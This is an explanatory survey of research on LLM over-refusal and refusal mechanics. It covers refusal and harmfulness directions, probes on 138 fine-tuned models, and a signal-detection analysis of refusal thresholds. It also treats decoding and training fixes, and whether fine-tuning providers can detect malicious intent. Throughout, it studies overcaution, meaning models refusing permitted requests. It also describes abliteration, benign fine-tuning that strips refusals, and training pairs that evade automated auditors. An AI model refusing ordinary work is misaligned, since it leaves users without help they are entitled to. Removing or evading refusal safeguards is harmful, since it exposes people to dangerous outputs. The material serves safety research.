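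The 11-category study by Joad and colleagues seems to suggest the opposite, since adding any of its distinct directions raised both refusal and over-refusal. With any of the directions added at moderate strength, Gemma 2 9B refused between 91 and 99 percent of the prompts it should decline. Over-refusal varied more, from 38 to 82 percent. But most of the milder directions caught up when Joad and colleagues doubled the strength, so the directions seem to differ more in how much strength they need than in the trade-off they produce.

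Both studies can be right, because adding a direction tests something different from removing one. In the two-number model, adding 5 to either number makes the model refuse an ordinary request, so two directions at right angles have the same effect when added. But removing the first direction, by setting its number to 0, makes the model answer both harmful requests and look-alikes, while removing the second makes it answer look-alikes but still refuse harmful requests. A study that only adds directions would therefore find one control for refusal, even though a study that removes them could find two.

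Similar evidence exists for refusals unrelated to harm. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compares a direction for requests a model declines because it lacks the knowledge with one for requests it declines as unsafe. Adding either direction generally made models refuse prompts they would otherwise answer, though the effect was strong in a Llama model and only slight in a Gemma model. Which direction was added affected the reason the model gave for refusing.

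The 11-category study is weaker evidence about over-refusal than it first appears. One of its 11 directions is labeled "over-refusal" and comes from XSTest. The paper lists a pool of 128 XSTest prompts on the refused side of that comparison, but elsewhere counts only 23 harmless XSTest prompts that the model refused. Most of the 128 must therefore have been harmful, so the direction is weak evidence about mistaken refusals.

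In a more relevant test in the paper's appendix, Joad and colleagues computed a direction from harmless prompts that the model had actually refused. Its cosine with the direction for justified refusals was only about 0.10, lower than any of Maskey's figures. But over-refusal directions from different data sets were also barely similar to one another. A direction computed from the 23 XSTest prompts had a cosine of 0.15 with over-refusal directions from the main data and 0.53 with directions for justified refusals. The mistaken refusals in XSTest therefore resembled justified refusals more than they resembled the mistaken refusals in the main data.

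That result comes from only 23 prompts and could easily change, but it fits Maskey's finding that over-refusal has no single direction of its own. It would also explain why Wang's vector usually worked best on the kind of prompt it came from. A developer removing over-refusal this way would probably need several vectors, each from a different kind of mistake, and would have to subtract the overlap with justified refusals from each one.

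### Recognising harm and refusing

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the harm in a request from the decision to refuse it, which a refusal direction can mix. They examined two places in the input. In a chat model, a few fixed tokens follow the user's request and mark where the answer should begin. These tokens are part of the chat template, the format in which the model receives conversations. Zhao and colleagues had noticed that models refused harmful requests much less when these tokens were missing, which suggested that refusal forms there.

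Zhao and colleagues compared the model's state at the last token of the request with its state at the last token of the template. They used four groups of requests: harmful and refused, harmful and answered, harmless and refused, and harmless and answered. At the end of the request, the states clustered by whether the request was harmful, so the harmless requests that the model refused lay close to the harmless ones it answered. At the end of the template, the states clustered by whether the model refused, and those same wrongly refused requests lay close to the harmful ones it refused.

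On this account, in many over-refusals the model's state at the end of the request represents the request as harmless. Mistaken and justified refusals would differ at that point and become similar just before the answer. This would help explain the overlap that Wang and Maskey found, since both computed their directions after the request, from template tokens or the final token of the input.

The difference between the model's internal states at the end of harmful and harmless requests gives a harmfulness direction. Zhao and colleagues report that in Llama 2 this direction has a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 with the refusal direction. Adding either direction to a harmless request makes the model refuse, so refusal alone can't be used to distinguish them. Zhao and colleagues therefore appended a question to each request, asking whether the request could cause harm, and told the model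 to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" if not. For a request about baking a cake, the model normally answers "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

For a harmful request, the normal answer is "Certainly". Subtracting the harmfulness direction or adding the refusal direction changed it to "No". The refusal direction pushed the model towards "No" whether or not that was the right answer, so it seems to promote words of refusal more than a judgement about the request.

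A reader of the researchers' summary on the forum LessWrong objected that "No" is an answer to the appended question, not a refusal. Zhao and colleagues replied that the direction's effect may be shallow, mostly making the model produce words associated with refusing. They added that without the instruction to choose between two words, the steered model might decline to answer or still say something like "No". The two directions still differ, but calling one of them a "refusal direction" overstates what it has been shown to do.

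Zhao and colleagues also found that harmfulness directions vary between kinds of risk, while refusal directions are more alike. They suggest this may be why fine-tuning a model to accept unsafe requests on one subject can weaken its safety on others. Training that acts on the shared refusal signal would affect every subject, but training that changes what the model classifies as harmful might affect only one. By the same reasoning, training a model to answer medical questions it wrongly refuses could also weaken its safety on other subjects.

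If recognition and refusal are separate, removing refusal should leave recognition in place. Zhao and colleagues report that fine-tuning models to accept harmful requests barely changed the harmfulness signal. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) found that a linear direction could separate harmful from harmless requests in 12 models, most of them small. The 12 included abliterated models, so the signal survives the removal of refusal, and base models with no chat training, so it probably exists before developers teach a model to refuse.

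### What 138 fine-tuned models kept

In the broadest test of this separation, *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (November 2026), Cao, Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned eight chat models on harmless data. The models came from five families and had 8 to 32 billion parameters. Training each one with low-rank adapters on five data sets, with three random seeds per data set, produced 120 fine-tuned models. The researchers made another 18 by training all the weights of two models on three of the data sets. Two language models judged the answers to 288 harmful requests and agreed on 98 percent of them.

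Cao and colleagues count a run as weakening refusal if harmful compliance rose by at least 10 points. The table covers the seven models of standard design and leaves out the eighth, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token.

| Training data | Content | Runs that weakened refusal | Typical change in harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | general instructions | 21 of 21 | +22 points |
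| Dolly | general instructions | 18 of 21 | +22 points |
| Code-Alpaca | programming instructions | 15 of 21 | +15 points |
| GSM8K | school mathematics | 3 of 21 | a few points at most |
| MedQA | medical exam questions | 0 of 21 | a few points at most |

The three exceptions for mathematics all came from OLMo 2 13B, where harmful compliance rose by 23 to 35 points. Programming instructions did less damage on average but produced the worst single result. One version of Ministral 8B complied with 91.7 percent of harmful requests, up from 24.3 percent. Refusal weakened less in the mixture-of-experts model than in most of the others. Training all the weights on any of the three instruction sets weakened refusal, bringing harmful compliance to between 41 and 84 percent. In total, 84 of the 138 models had weaker refusals than before.

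To find out whether these models could still distinguish harmful requests, Cao and colleagues used linear probes. A probe gives each internal state x a score

s = aᵀx + b

with a and b chosen so that harmful requests score high and harmless ones low. They fitted the probes on the original models and then froze them, applying the same a and b to every fine-tuned version. A new probe for each version would show only that the information was still somewhere in the state. A frozen probe shows that it is still there in the same form. They measured the separation between the two kinds of request as

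d′ = (s̄_harmful − s̄_harmless) / σ

where s̄ is a group's average score and σ is the typical spread of scores within a group. Dividing the value after fine-tuning by the value before gives the share of the separation that the model has kept.

At the last token of the request, all 138 models kept 97 to 113 percent of the separation. At the original threshold, the probe classified at least 97.7 percent of requests correctly in every model, including the one that complied with 91.7 percent of harmful requests. The states had moved, and in models with weakened refusal they had moved by about half the original distance between the harmful and harmless averages. But the difference that the probe measures changed little.

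The results differed at the last token of the template, just before the answer, where models that still refused kept a median of 87 percent of the separation and models with weakened refusal kept 38 percent. The harmful requests had moved towards the harmless ones, which stayed where they were. With the original threshold, the probe missed a median of 39 percent of harmful requests here, compared with at most 3 percent at the end of the request. It never flagged a harmless request, and it still almost always scored harmful requests above harmless ones.

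The more a model's harmful compliance rose, the less separation tended to remain at the end of the template, just before the answer. Across the 138 models, the rank correlation between the two was −0.87 there and 0.16 at the end of the request. Individual requests showed the same pattern. On a scale where the original model's average is 0 for harmless requests and 1 for harmful ones, the requests that a fine-tuned model answered had a median of 0.39 at the end of the template, compared with 0.62 for those it still refused. At the end of the request, the median for the answered ones was still 0.95.

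The original model had not scored most of these requests as borderline. Its scores predicted poorly which ones a fine-tuned version would answer, but the fine-tuned version's own scores predicted this fairly well.

The change also came early in training. In runs that ended with weakened refusal, the separation before the answer had fallen to a median of 50 percent by step 25 of 200, while harmful compliance had risen by only 9 of its eventual 22 points. A company that stopped training early because refusals still looked mostly intact might already have caused most of the internal change.

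### How much the probes establish

Any fine-tuning changes the state from which a model computes its first word, so a probe's separation there would probably fall even if the fine-tuning had nothing to do with refusal. Cao and colleagues checked this with a probe for whether a request was longer than average. Before the answer, this length probe kept 58 percent of its separation in models with weakened refusal and 72 percent in the others. The harm probe kept less than the length probe in the models with weakened refusal and more in the others, so general disturbance does not explain the result. New harm probes fitted to the models with weakened refusal had 67 percent of the original separation before the answer, compared with 38 percent for the frozen probes, so part of the apparent loss was a change in how the state encodes harm.

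The near-perfect scores at the end of the request are weaker evidence than they appear, because the harmful and harmless requests came from different data sets and a probe can learn to recognise the source. Matching requests by length made no difference. On requests from new sources, the probes were weaker even in the original models. Models with weakened refusal kept a median of 84 percent of the separation at the end of the request and 46 percent before the answer. Separation therefore still fell more before the answer, but the claim that recognition remains fully intact holds only for requests like those used to fit the probes.

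These new sources included the look-alikes in OR-Bench's hard subset, the most relevant ones for over-refusal. In the original models, the probe at the end of the template flagged 97 to 99 percent of the new harmful requests, but also 47 to 83 percent of the look-alikes. The probe at the end of the request flagged only 1 to 6 percent of the look-alikes, but only 27 to 51 percent of the harmful requests. This supports Zhao's view that many over-refusals arise after the model has represented the request as harmless. But neither probe, at its original threshold, distinguished the two kinds of request well. A developer who made refusal follow the signal at the end of the request would eliminate most over-refusals but let through about half or more of the harmful requests.

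A more basic limitation is that a model may not use the information a probe reads from its state. The length probe, for example, read a request's length quite reliably from the state before the answer, but there is no reason to think that length decides whether a model refuses. Likewise, the harm signal at the end of the request might survive fine-tuning because later layers don't use it, and its survival would then do little to explain why a model refuses or stops refusing. Cao and colleagues make no causal claim about either position. Zhao's steering experiments show that changing the harm signal can change a model's answers, but only in models whose refusals were intact. Guo's idea of a broken link between recognition and refusal fits both sets of results, but Guo's placement of the break late in the network does not.

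All 138 models came from supervised fine-tuning on ordinary data. None was trained on preference pairs or on harmless requests that the model had refused, although this kind of training matters most for over-refusal. It might affect only the shared step before the answer, as training on ordinary instructions seems to, or it might also change how the model represents harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

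If the weak point is the link between recognition and refusal, a developer could try to strengthen it. *HARC* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method that couples the harmfulness and refusal directions, both in the request and in the answer, and reports better safety without a loss of general ability. The method is meant to stop attacks that suppress these signals. In principle, tighter coupling could also reduce over-refusal, because the model would be less likely to refuse requests it had recognized as harmless. It could not correct cases where the model mistakes a harmless request for a harmful one.

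## Lowering the refusal threshold versus telling harm apart better

A developer who cannot cleanly separate mistaken from justified refusals inside a finished model can still train it to tell them apart, or intervene while it writes its answer. Many such methods reduce over-refusal, but so does abliteration, so it also matters whether the model complies with more harmful requests. Over-refusal reduction is calibrated when the model refuses fewer harmless requests without complying with more harmful ones.

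### Two ways to refuse less

Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar, describes decisions in which two kinds of input look partly alike. Suppose a model gives every request a harm score and refuses when the score exceeds a threshold t. The scores of harmless requests follow a bell curve with mean 0 and spread (standard deviation) 1. The scores of harmful requests follow a curve with mean d and the same spread. Then

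over-refusal = 1 − Φ(t)

harmful compliance = Φ(t − d)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The threshold t determines how readily the model refuses, and the distance d measures its discrimination, much as d′ did for the probes that Cao and colleagues used.

| Harmful mean d | Threshold t | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 16% | 16% |
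| 2 | 2 | 2% | 50% |
| 2 | 5 | practically 0% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 2 | 2% | 2% |

People often call making a model refuse less "lowering the refusal threshold", but on this scale it means raising t, because a request must then look more harmful before the model refuses it. Raising t from 1 to 2 nearly eliminates over-refusal but lets through half of the harmful requests. Raising it to 5 removes refusal almost completely, and in the limit no request reaches the threshold. Reducing over-refusal only by moving the threshold is therefore a weaker form of refusal removal. In the last row t is also 2, but the model distinguishes harmful from harmless requests better, so over-refusal and harmful compliance are both low. If d stays the same, reducing over-refusal always increases harmful compliance, so calibrated reduction requires better discrimination.

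The formulas also work in reverse. Given both error rates,

d = Φ⁻¹(1 − over-refusal) − Φ⁻¹(harmful compliance)

which makes it possible to check whether a published improvement is more than a moved threshold. Karaman, Zabir and colleagues (2024), in *POROver*, trained copies of Microsoft's Phi-3 on 20,000 ordinary instructions, using answers from GPT-3 for one copy and from the newer GPT-4o for another. On OR-Bench, the copy trained on GPT-4o's answers gave unsafe answers to 8.6 percent of harmful prompts instead of 44.6 percent, but its over-refusal was 20.0 percent instead of 2.0. The F1 score, which combines safety and usefulness in one number, rose from 70.8 to 85.3. Yet d is 2.2 for both copies. The second model was more cautious and no better at telling harm apart, so a combined score can reward a moved threshold as if it were progress.

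These values of d are rough. They assume bell curves of equal spread, and they are comparable only between models evaluated on the same tests. They also become unreliable when harmful compliance is close to zero, because a handful of prompts determines the result.

A test can also miss a lowered threshold if its harmful prompts are too easy to recognize. Suppose a developer moves the threshold from 1 to 3. On harmful prompts with a mean score of 2, compliance rises from 16 to 84 percent. On blatant ones with a mean of 6, it rises from almost zero to 0.1 percent, and a test with a few hundred such prompts would probably show no change. Several widely used test sets may be this easy. Karaman and colleagues found that on three older sets, their model gave safe answers to more than 95 percent of harmful prompts before it was trained on any safety data.

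### What one-sided data leave out

One-sided data, such as Yoon and colleagues' ten pairs, contain only harmless prompts with answers marked as better than refusals. In the simple model, the error that training reduces is then 1 − Φ(t), which falls towards zero as the threshold rises. Training could also lower the harm scores of the harmless prompts, but raising the threshold is enough to reduce the error.

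Adding an equal number of harmful prompts, with refusal marked as better, changes the error to

1 − Φ(t) + Φ(t − d)

When d is 2, this sum is smallest at a threshold of 1, where it equals 0.32. At a threshold of 5 it is almost 1. Once the threshold is at its best value, only a larger d can reduce the error further, so training has to use whatever distinguishes the two kinds of prompt.

The ratio of harmless to harmful prompts also matters. With twelve harmless prompts for every harmful one, and d still at 2, a threshold of about 2.2 minimizes the number of errors, but the model would then comply with about 60 percent of harmful requests. Two-sided data therefore make a good solution possible but don't guarantee it. The harmful examples also have to lie near the boundary, because if they are all blatant, the model can raise its threshold a long way before it gets any of them wrong.

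POROver used almost exactly this ratio. For each of 2,013 harmless prompts that their Phi-3 model refused, Karaman and colleagues marked a helpful answer from GPT-4o as better than the refusal. They added 166 harmful prompts, chosen because GPT-4o had given both a clearly safe and a clearly unsafe answer to each, and marked the safe answer as better. After DPO on these pairs, over-refusal on OR-Bench fell from 45.2 to 15.0 percent, while unsafe answers to the benchmark's harmful prompts rose only from 1.5 to 2.1 percent. Moving the threshold alone would have raised unsafe answers to about 10 percent, so d must have increased, from about 2.3 to 3.1.

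The small rise is four prompts out of 655 and may be noise. A bigger concern is that the same classifier, Llama Guard 2, selected the safe and unsafe answers for training and scored the results, so the model may partly have learned to produce answers that it rates as safe. XSTest adds little evidence, because the model gave no unsafe answers to its harmful prompts before or after training. Still, the rise is very small compared with the effect of Yoon's one-sided pairs, which raised harmful compliance to 87 percent in a Llama model. The models and prompts differed, but this difference is what one would expect if the 166 harmful prompts kept the refusal threshold from falling.

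### Changing how a model learns to refuse

Several other methods act earlier, while the model is still learning to refuse. Tests of these methods compare two ways of training a model rather than one model before and after a correction. Because the methods change how the model learns to refuse, they are mostly useful to developers and people who build on open-weight models. A customer who can only fine-tune a finished model cannot apply most of them.

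Lu and colleagues attribute over-refusal to the similarity K between harmful prompts and their harmless look-alikes, and they reduce K before safety training begins. In this step, called contrastive refinement, they feed the model 250 harmless XSTest prompts and 500 harmful ones, and adjust its early and middle layers so that internal states become more alike within each group and less alike between groups. The loss has the strongest effect on the pairs that are hardest to separate. They then do ordinary safety training on harmful prompts with refusals.

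They compared this with ordinary safety training alone and with safety training that also included the harmless look-alikes. The table shows over-refusal on OR-Bench's hard subset, and then the share of harmful prompts that received unsafe answers.

| Model | Ordinary safety training | With look-alikes added | With contrastive refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28% / 28% | 31% / 23% | 17% / 19% |
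| Qwen2.5 7B | 66% / 5% | 47% / 5% | 29% / 6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 41% / 7% | 41% / 9% | 15% / 9% |

Adding look-alikes makes the training data more two-sided, but it clearly reduced over-refusal only in the middle model. Contrastive refinement reduced it in all three. The smallest model gives the best evidence of improved discrimination, because its harmful compliance had plenty of room to rise, yet both that and its over-refusal fell. In the larger models, harmful compliance rose by a point or two on prompts that were probably too easy, since Karaman's model did well on two of the five harmful test sets without any safety training. Contrastive refinement also lowered some knowledge scores. Llama 3's score fell from 45 to 39 percent on one set of science questions and from 56 to 51 on another.

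*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* addresses the same overlap differently, using GPT-4o to rewrite each harmful training request into a harmless one that keeps as much of the wording as possible. For example, a request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents becomes one about opening the cabinet and retrieving the documents legally. The model being trained then learns to refuse the original and answer the rewritten version. The paper compares this method with safety training that uses harmless examples from Alpaca.

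Two of the three models were public versions with refusal already removed, so the training had to restore it. After training on about 22,000 Alpaca examples, the Llama 3 version refused 99.9 percent of OR-Bench's hard harmless prompts. It refused slightly fewer of the harmful prompts in SORRY-Bench, 98.6 percent, so its refusals had little to do with harm. With only 248 matched examples, it refused 59.2 percent of the hard harmless prompts. But it also complied with more harmful prompts, 8.0 percent instead of 1.4 on SORRY-Bench and 2.1 percent instead of 0 on HEx-PHI. With reinforcement learning instead, compliance on SORRY-Bench was 25.3 percent with matched examples and 8.2 percent with Alpaca.

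These models did discriminate better, since refusing nearly everything requires no discrimination. But the matched examples also raised the threshold, so the method does not meet the definition of calibrated reduction. A further experiment made the harmless examples progressively less like the harmful requests. Refusal of ordinary user questions rose from 21 to 55 and then 60 percent, while compliance on SORRY-Bench fell from 8.0 percent to about 4. So the examples that reduced over-refusal most also weakened justified refusals most. All these figures are rough because they come from keyword counts.

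### Explaining a refusal without announcing it

Most safety examples begin with a sentence such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" and then explain why. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) tested which part causes over-refusal. They fine-tuned four base models, which had no earlier chat training, on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 safety examples. They moved, changed or removed the refusal sentence in different versions, and kept the requests and explanations as similar as possible.

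Llama-3.1 8B refused 61 percent of XSTest's harmless prompts when it was trained on the refusal sentence and the reasons together. This over-refusal rate was 40 percent when the refusal sentence came at the end of the answer, and 29 percent when the model was trained on the reasons alone. The model trained on reasons alone gave instructions for blowing up a balloon but replied that blowing up a house is illegal and dangerous. Reasons that named the requested act worked better than generic ones and lowered over-refusal to 20 percent. Mistral 7B followed the same pattern, with 51 percent over-refusal for the full answer and 25 percent for the reasons alone.

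Harmful compliance rose slightly on two sets of plainly worded harmful requests. On MaliciousInstruct it rose from 2 to 6 percent in Llama and from 0 to 6 percent in Mistral. On AdvBench it stayed at 2 percent in Llama and rose from 1 to 4 percent in Mistral. Kim and Kim also ran four harder tests, including HarmBench and a collection of disguised requests. Average harmful compliance on these was 20 percent for Llama with the reasons alone and 21 percent with the full answer, compared with 15 and 16 percent for Mistral.

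The harder tests make this some of the most convincing evidence that models can get better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. If a lower refusal threshold alone had caused Llama's fall in over-refusal, its compliance on those tests would have risen from 21 to around 50 percent, but it didn't rise at all. The measurement has a weakness, because a model that never says it is refusing is harder to grade, and the language model that graded the answers had also prepared the training examples. On harmless prompts, its grades agreed well with those of human readers (kappa 0.81).

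Kim and Kim's explanation is that a fixed refusal sentence makes it easy to learn a shortcut from risky words to refusal. They added the sentence only to training answers for requests containing one particular word. When that word was "shoot", the model complied with 72 percent of harmless "shoot" questions, compared with 88 percent after training on reasons alone, and its compliance with "kill" and "steal" questions hardly changed. The result for "money" is less clear, because compliance with harmless "money" questions fell from 60 to 36 percent when the sentence accompanied that word, but also fell to 42 percent when it accompanied any of the other words.

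A fixed opening sentence can cause over-refusal even if it isn't a refusal. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" before every explanation, over-refusal on XSTest was 56 percent, nearly as high as with a real refusal. With fifteen differently worded refusals, it was 45 percent. Uniform wording therefore seems to cause much of the over-refusal. This fits an earlier result from POROver, in which Karaman and colleagues replaced short refusals from GPT-3.5 with more detailed ones from GPT-4o, and over-refusal on OR-Bench fell from 94.4 to 45.2 percent. However, they used ten times as many examples for the second figure, so the comparison is not exact.

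### Protecting harmful examples that look harmless

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, start from models that already refuse and train them to withstand jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past refusal. Their training pushes the model's internal states for harmful requests and answers away from the original ones. To keep harmless look-alikes from moving too, they give each harmful example a weight

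wᵢ ∝ exp(−cos(hᵢ, h̄) / T)

where hᵢ is the model's state for that example, h̄ is its average state for over-refused prompts, and T controls how much the weights differ. Harmful examples that resemble over-refused prompts therefore count for less. The training also places refusals after the beginning of a harmful answer, so that the model has more context when it refuses.

The results differ greatly between models. The table gives averages over three runs, with harmful compliance measured under a range of jailbreaks.

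| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 40.3 → 25.4% | 13.7 → 8.6% | 1.3 → 2.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 13.5 → 21.0% | 46.1 → 12.2% | 1.2 → 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.1 → 14.8% | 18.1 → 17.1% | 1.9 → 2.0 |

For Llama 3 this is calibrated reduction on a difficult test, and because both errors fell, the conclusion does not depend on the bell-curve assumption. Mistral also got better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, but it became safer while over-refusing more than before. Qwen hardly changed. Ordinary DPO safety training on Llama 3 reduced harmful compliance to 5.2 percent but raised over-refusal to 55.9 percent. The resulting d of 1.5 is close to the original 1.3, so DPO mostly moved the threshold towards refusing more.

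### Correcting refusals as the model writes

A company can also leave the weights alone and change how the model chooses its words. Qi, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Please refuse to answer me!*, compute the model's next-token probabilities twice, once normally and once with the system prompt that gives the paper its title. The difference shows which tokens belong to a refusal:

ΔP = softmax[ f(y | p*, x) − f(y | x) ]

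Here x is the user's request, p* is the added prompt, and f is the raw score the model gives to each possible next token y. Adding a multiple of ΔP to the probabilities makes refusal more likely, and subtracting it makes refusal less likely.

Always subtracting ΔP would also suppress justified refusals, so the method first compares the model's predictions with and without the instruction to refuse. If both favour the same token with similar confidence, the method adds ΔP. Otherwise it subtracts ΔP. For the question about killing someone in *Call of Duty*, one model without the instruction gave "I" a probability of only 61 percent as its first word. The method uses this kind of uncertainty as a second harm score. It intervenes only in the first few tokens, so it slows the model by only about 3 percent.

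The table gives averages over three models with eight or nine billion parameters. Self-contrastive decoding (SelfCD) is an older method that always subtracts and uses a milder prompt.

| Method | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 29.5% | 0.52% | 3.1 |
| Always subtract | 14.8% | 2.52% | 3.0 |
| Adaptive | 19.2% | 0.45% | 3.5 |
| SelfCD | 21.7% | 6.86% | 2.3 |

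Always subtracting moved the refusal threshold but barely changed how well the models told harmful prompts from harmless ones. SelfCD made them worse at this, and one model's refusals of JailbreakBench's 100 harmful prompts fell from 99 to 85. The harmful prompts were too easy to establish whether the adaptive version is as calibrated as it appears. The models refused more than 99 percent of them from the start, presumably with high confidence, and the method doesn't change confident refusals. The risk is with harmful requests that a model refuses with low confidence, and these tests contained very few.

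Other decoding methods show the trade-off more directly. *Mitigating LLM Over-Refusal via Dynamic Semantic Routing Calibration* (2026) varies how many tokens the model writes before a correction begins. Longer delays reduced over-refusal more but made the model less safe. Decoding methods can also further reduce over-refusal in a better-trained model. When Kim and Kim applied SelfCD to their Llama model trained on reasons alone, over-refusal on XSTest fell from 29 to 20 percent, while harmful compliance rose from 2 to 4 percent on AdvBench and from 6 to 7 percent on MaliciousInstruct.

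Yuan and colleagues tried to correct over-refusal by finding the word that triggers it. A standard attribution method, which estimates how much each word contributes to the output, correctly identified the trigger about 82 percent of the time. They then told the model to ignore the word, had a language model rephrase the request without it, or reduced the model's attention to it. In all four Llama models they tested, each method increased compliance with harmless prompts but also with unsafe ones, although the paper's abstract describes safety protections as robust.

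Rephrasing did better than reducing attention. Reducing attention in Llama 3 8B raised compliance with harmless prompts from 88.4 to 93.6 percent and with unsafe ones from 65.0 to 78.5 percent. Its d fell slightly, from 0.8 to 0.7, so the gain came entirely from a lower refusal threshold. Rephrasing in Llama-3.1 8B raised harmless compliance from 91.6 to 98.7 percent and unsafe compliance only from 68.5 to 70.0 percent, so it improved discrimination and was very nearly calibrated. Rephrasing probably did better because a good paraphrase preserves the meaning of a harmful request, so the model can still recognise it, whereas reducing attention to "bomb" hides the same evidence in harmful and harmless requests.

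### Judging the answer instead of the request

These methods mostly treat a request as something to answer or refuse. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) trains the model on the safety of its output. Yuan and colleagues cite it as an alternative to rigid refusal rules. The reward penalises answers that contain disallowed content, more heavily if the content is more dangerous, and otherwise favours more helpful answers. OpenAI introduced this training with GPT-5.

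In the signal detection model, the harm score then belongs to each possible answer instead of to the request. A shopkeeper who asks about shoplifting can get a description of common methods and their warning signs without instructions for defeating a particular security tag. The language model does not have to guess whether the shopkeeper is a thief, because the same answer is acceptable for both. This should reduce over-refusal most for requests with both honest and harmful uses, where telling users apart is hardest. It helps less when the honest user needs the dangerous detail itself. A nurse and a poisoner may both ask for the lethal dose of a drug, and the number is useful to both however it is worded.

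After this kind of training, an answer can still give away too much or be too vague to help, and a count of refusals measures neither error. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, gives away too much when it declines an explicit request and then supplies closely related details, as it tends to do. A developer who adopts this training therefore needs tests that grade how useful an answer is both to an honest user and to a dangerous one.

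Some later methods also wait for an answer before deciding. *RISA* (2026) checks whether the model's first response was a refusal, combines this with a score for whether it should have been one, and treats wrongly answered and wrongly refused requests differently. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (Kim and Kumar, 2026) applies the idea to reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. Kim and Kumar found that when these models consider a harmful request, their reasoning usually stays safe, and that when it does become harmful, the answer tends to as well. They think much safety reasoning merely confirms a decision the model has already made.

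Their model, SEAR, has 1.5 billion parameters and learns by reinforcement learning to explore the harmful reading of a request and then answer safely. For harmful prompts the two parts of the output have separate rewards:

reasoning: min(M(z), 0.3)

answer: 1 − M(y)

where z is the reasoning, y is the answer, and M is the harmfulness score from an automatic moderation tool. The cap of 0.3 stops the model from gaining anything by making its reasoning more and more harmful. For harmless prompts the reward is for being helpful and not refusing, so the training is two-sided. Keeping the rewards separate turned out to be necessary. When Kim and Kumar added them together and applied the sum to the whole output, the reasoning became steadily more harmful, even on harmless tasks, and the answers to those tasks got worse.

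SEAR's evaluation measured harmful compliance on HarmBench prompts under two automated jailbreak methods, and over-refusal on XSTest and two other sets. SEAR scored 0.930, compared with 0.892 for a model trained on the same data with a reward for the answer alone. The score is the quadratic mean of the two success rates, √[(a² + b²)/2], which is a poor measure of balance. A score of 0.930 could mean 93 percent on both tests, or 100 percent on one and 85 on the other, and a model that refused everything would score 0.71. The tests were hard enough to reveal a loss of safety, but we cannot tell from the combined scores alone whether SEAR is better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones or only has a different refusal threshold.

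A separate test supports the claim that SEAR can recover from harmful reasoning. Kim and Kumar replaced the start of each model's reasoning with harmful text from an abliterated model, then let the original model continue. On one set of harmful prompts, SEAR's answers had an average safety score of 0.901, against 0.869 for the model rewarded only for its answer and 0.610 for an ordinary Qwen model of similar size. But anyone who runs an open-weight model can also read its reasoning. In one of the paper's examples, SEAR works through how to blackmail someone with explicit images before it declines to help, so the user can still read some harmful content.

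## Whether purpose can be read from a training request

A company that sells fine-tuning sees the examples a customer uploads, but not the customer's reason for uploading them. The reason matters because preference pairs meant to reduce over-refusal can also remove refusal, as they did in the experiments of Yoon and colleagues. The argument that a provider cannot infer purpose from the examples has two premises:

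1. A customer who wants fewer mistaken refusals and a customer who wants no refusals at all can submit identical data.
2. Identical data produce identical models, if the starting model and the training settings are also the same.

If an honest customer and a malicious one submit identical data, inspecting the data cannot tell them apart. If the identical data also produce identical models, the honest customer's model will be as dangerous as the malicious customer's.

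### How well the premises hold

Honest and malicious customers can submit the same data. Yoon and colleagues built pairs from harmless XSTest prompts that a model had refused, exactly as an honest customer would. Their ten everyday pairs fit an honest purpose less well, because the model already answered those prompts and a customer trying to correct mistaken refusals would have little reason to include them. A provider could check for this by running the original model on the customer's prompts and counting how many it refuses. But a malicious customer could pass the check by collecting prompts that the model does refuse, and in Yoon's tests on Llama-3.1 8B such prompts did at least as much damage as the everyday ones.

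A provider could also consider how likely each kind of customer is to send a given data set:

odds of malice after seeing the data = odds before × P(data | malicious) / P(data | honest)

Suppose one customer in 1,000 is malicious, and that small data sets in which every rejected answer is a refusal are ten times as common among malicious customers as among honest ones. A customer who sends such a data set then has about a 1 in 100 chance of being malicious. If the provider rejected all such customers, it would turn away about 99 honest ones for every malicious one. Malicious customers can also choose data that is equally common among honest customers, in which case the provider can't infer purpose from the data.

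However, imitating honest customers can work against a malicious customer's aim. If honest customers normally included harmful prompts with the refusal marked as better, anyone who copied them would also be training the model to keep refusing such prompts. The argument is a problem for safety mainly because honest customers can plausibly send data without these examples.

Identical data do not always produce identical models, but the premise that they do holds well enough for the argument. Training involves chance, and Cao, Lyu and colleagues found that harmful compliance can differ considerably between runs on the same data. The starting model also matters, since Lu, Tang and Cavallaro got different changes in two models from the same pairs. But two customers of one service start from the same model, and chance is no more likely to give the honest customer the model that complies less with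 harmful requests.

The argument covers only the data. A provider may also know who the customer is, can often see how the customer uses the model, and can test the model after training. A provider can also recognise dangerous data without knowing the customer's purpose. If refusal is the worse answer in every preference pair, the data are risky whoever sent them. The score that He and colleagues used to measure how far an example pushes a model away from refusing does not depend on purpose either, although they tested it on supervised examples, not preference pairs.

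For many decisions, a provider doesn't need to know the purpose of a training request. A hospital might train a medical chatbot with good intentions and then open it to the public. If the training removed the model's refusals, anyone could use it for harm.

### What automated auditors flagged

Yoon and colleagues tested whether automated checks could detect malicious intent in their over-refusal pairs and in four other sets of harmless training data that weaken refusal. They used OpenAI's moderation filter, which flags unsafe content, and five language models instructed to look for hidden malicious intent. They ran each model ten times on every example.

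| What the data teach | Flagged by the moderation filter | Flagged by the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer helpful answers to refusals | 0% | 0–8% |
| Begin every answer by agreeing | 0% | 0% |
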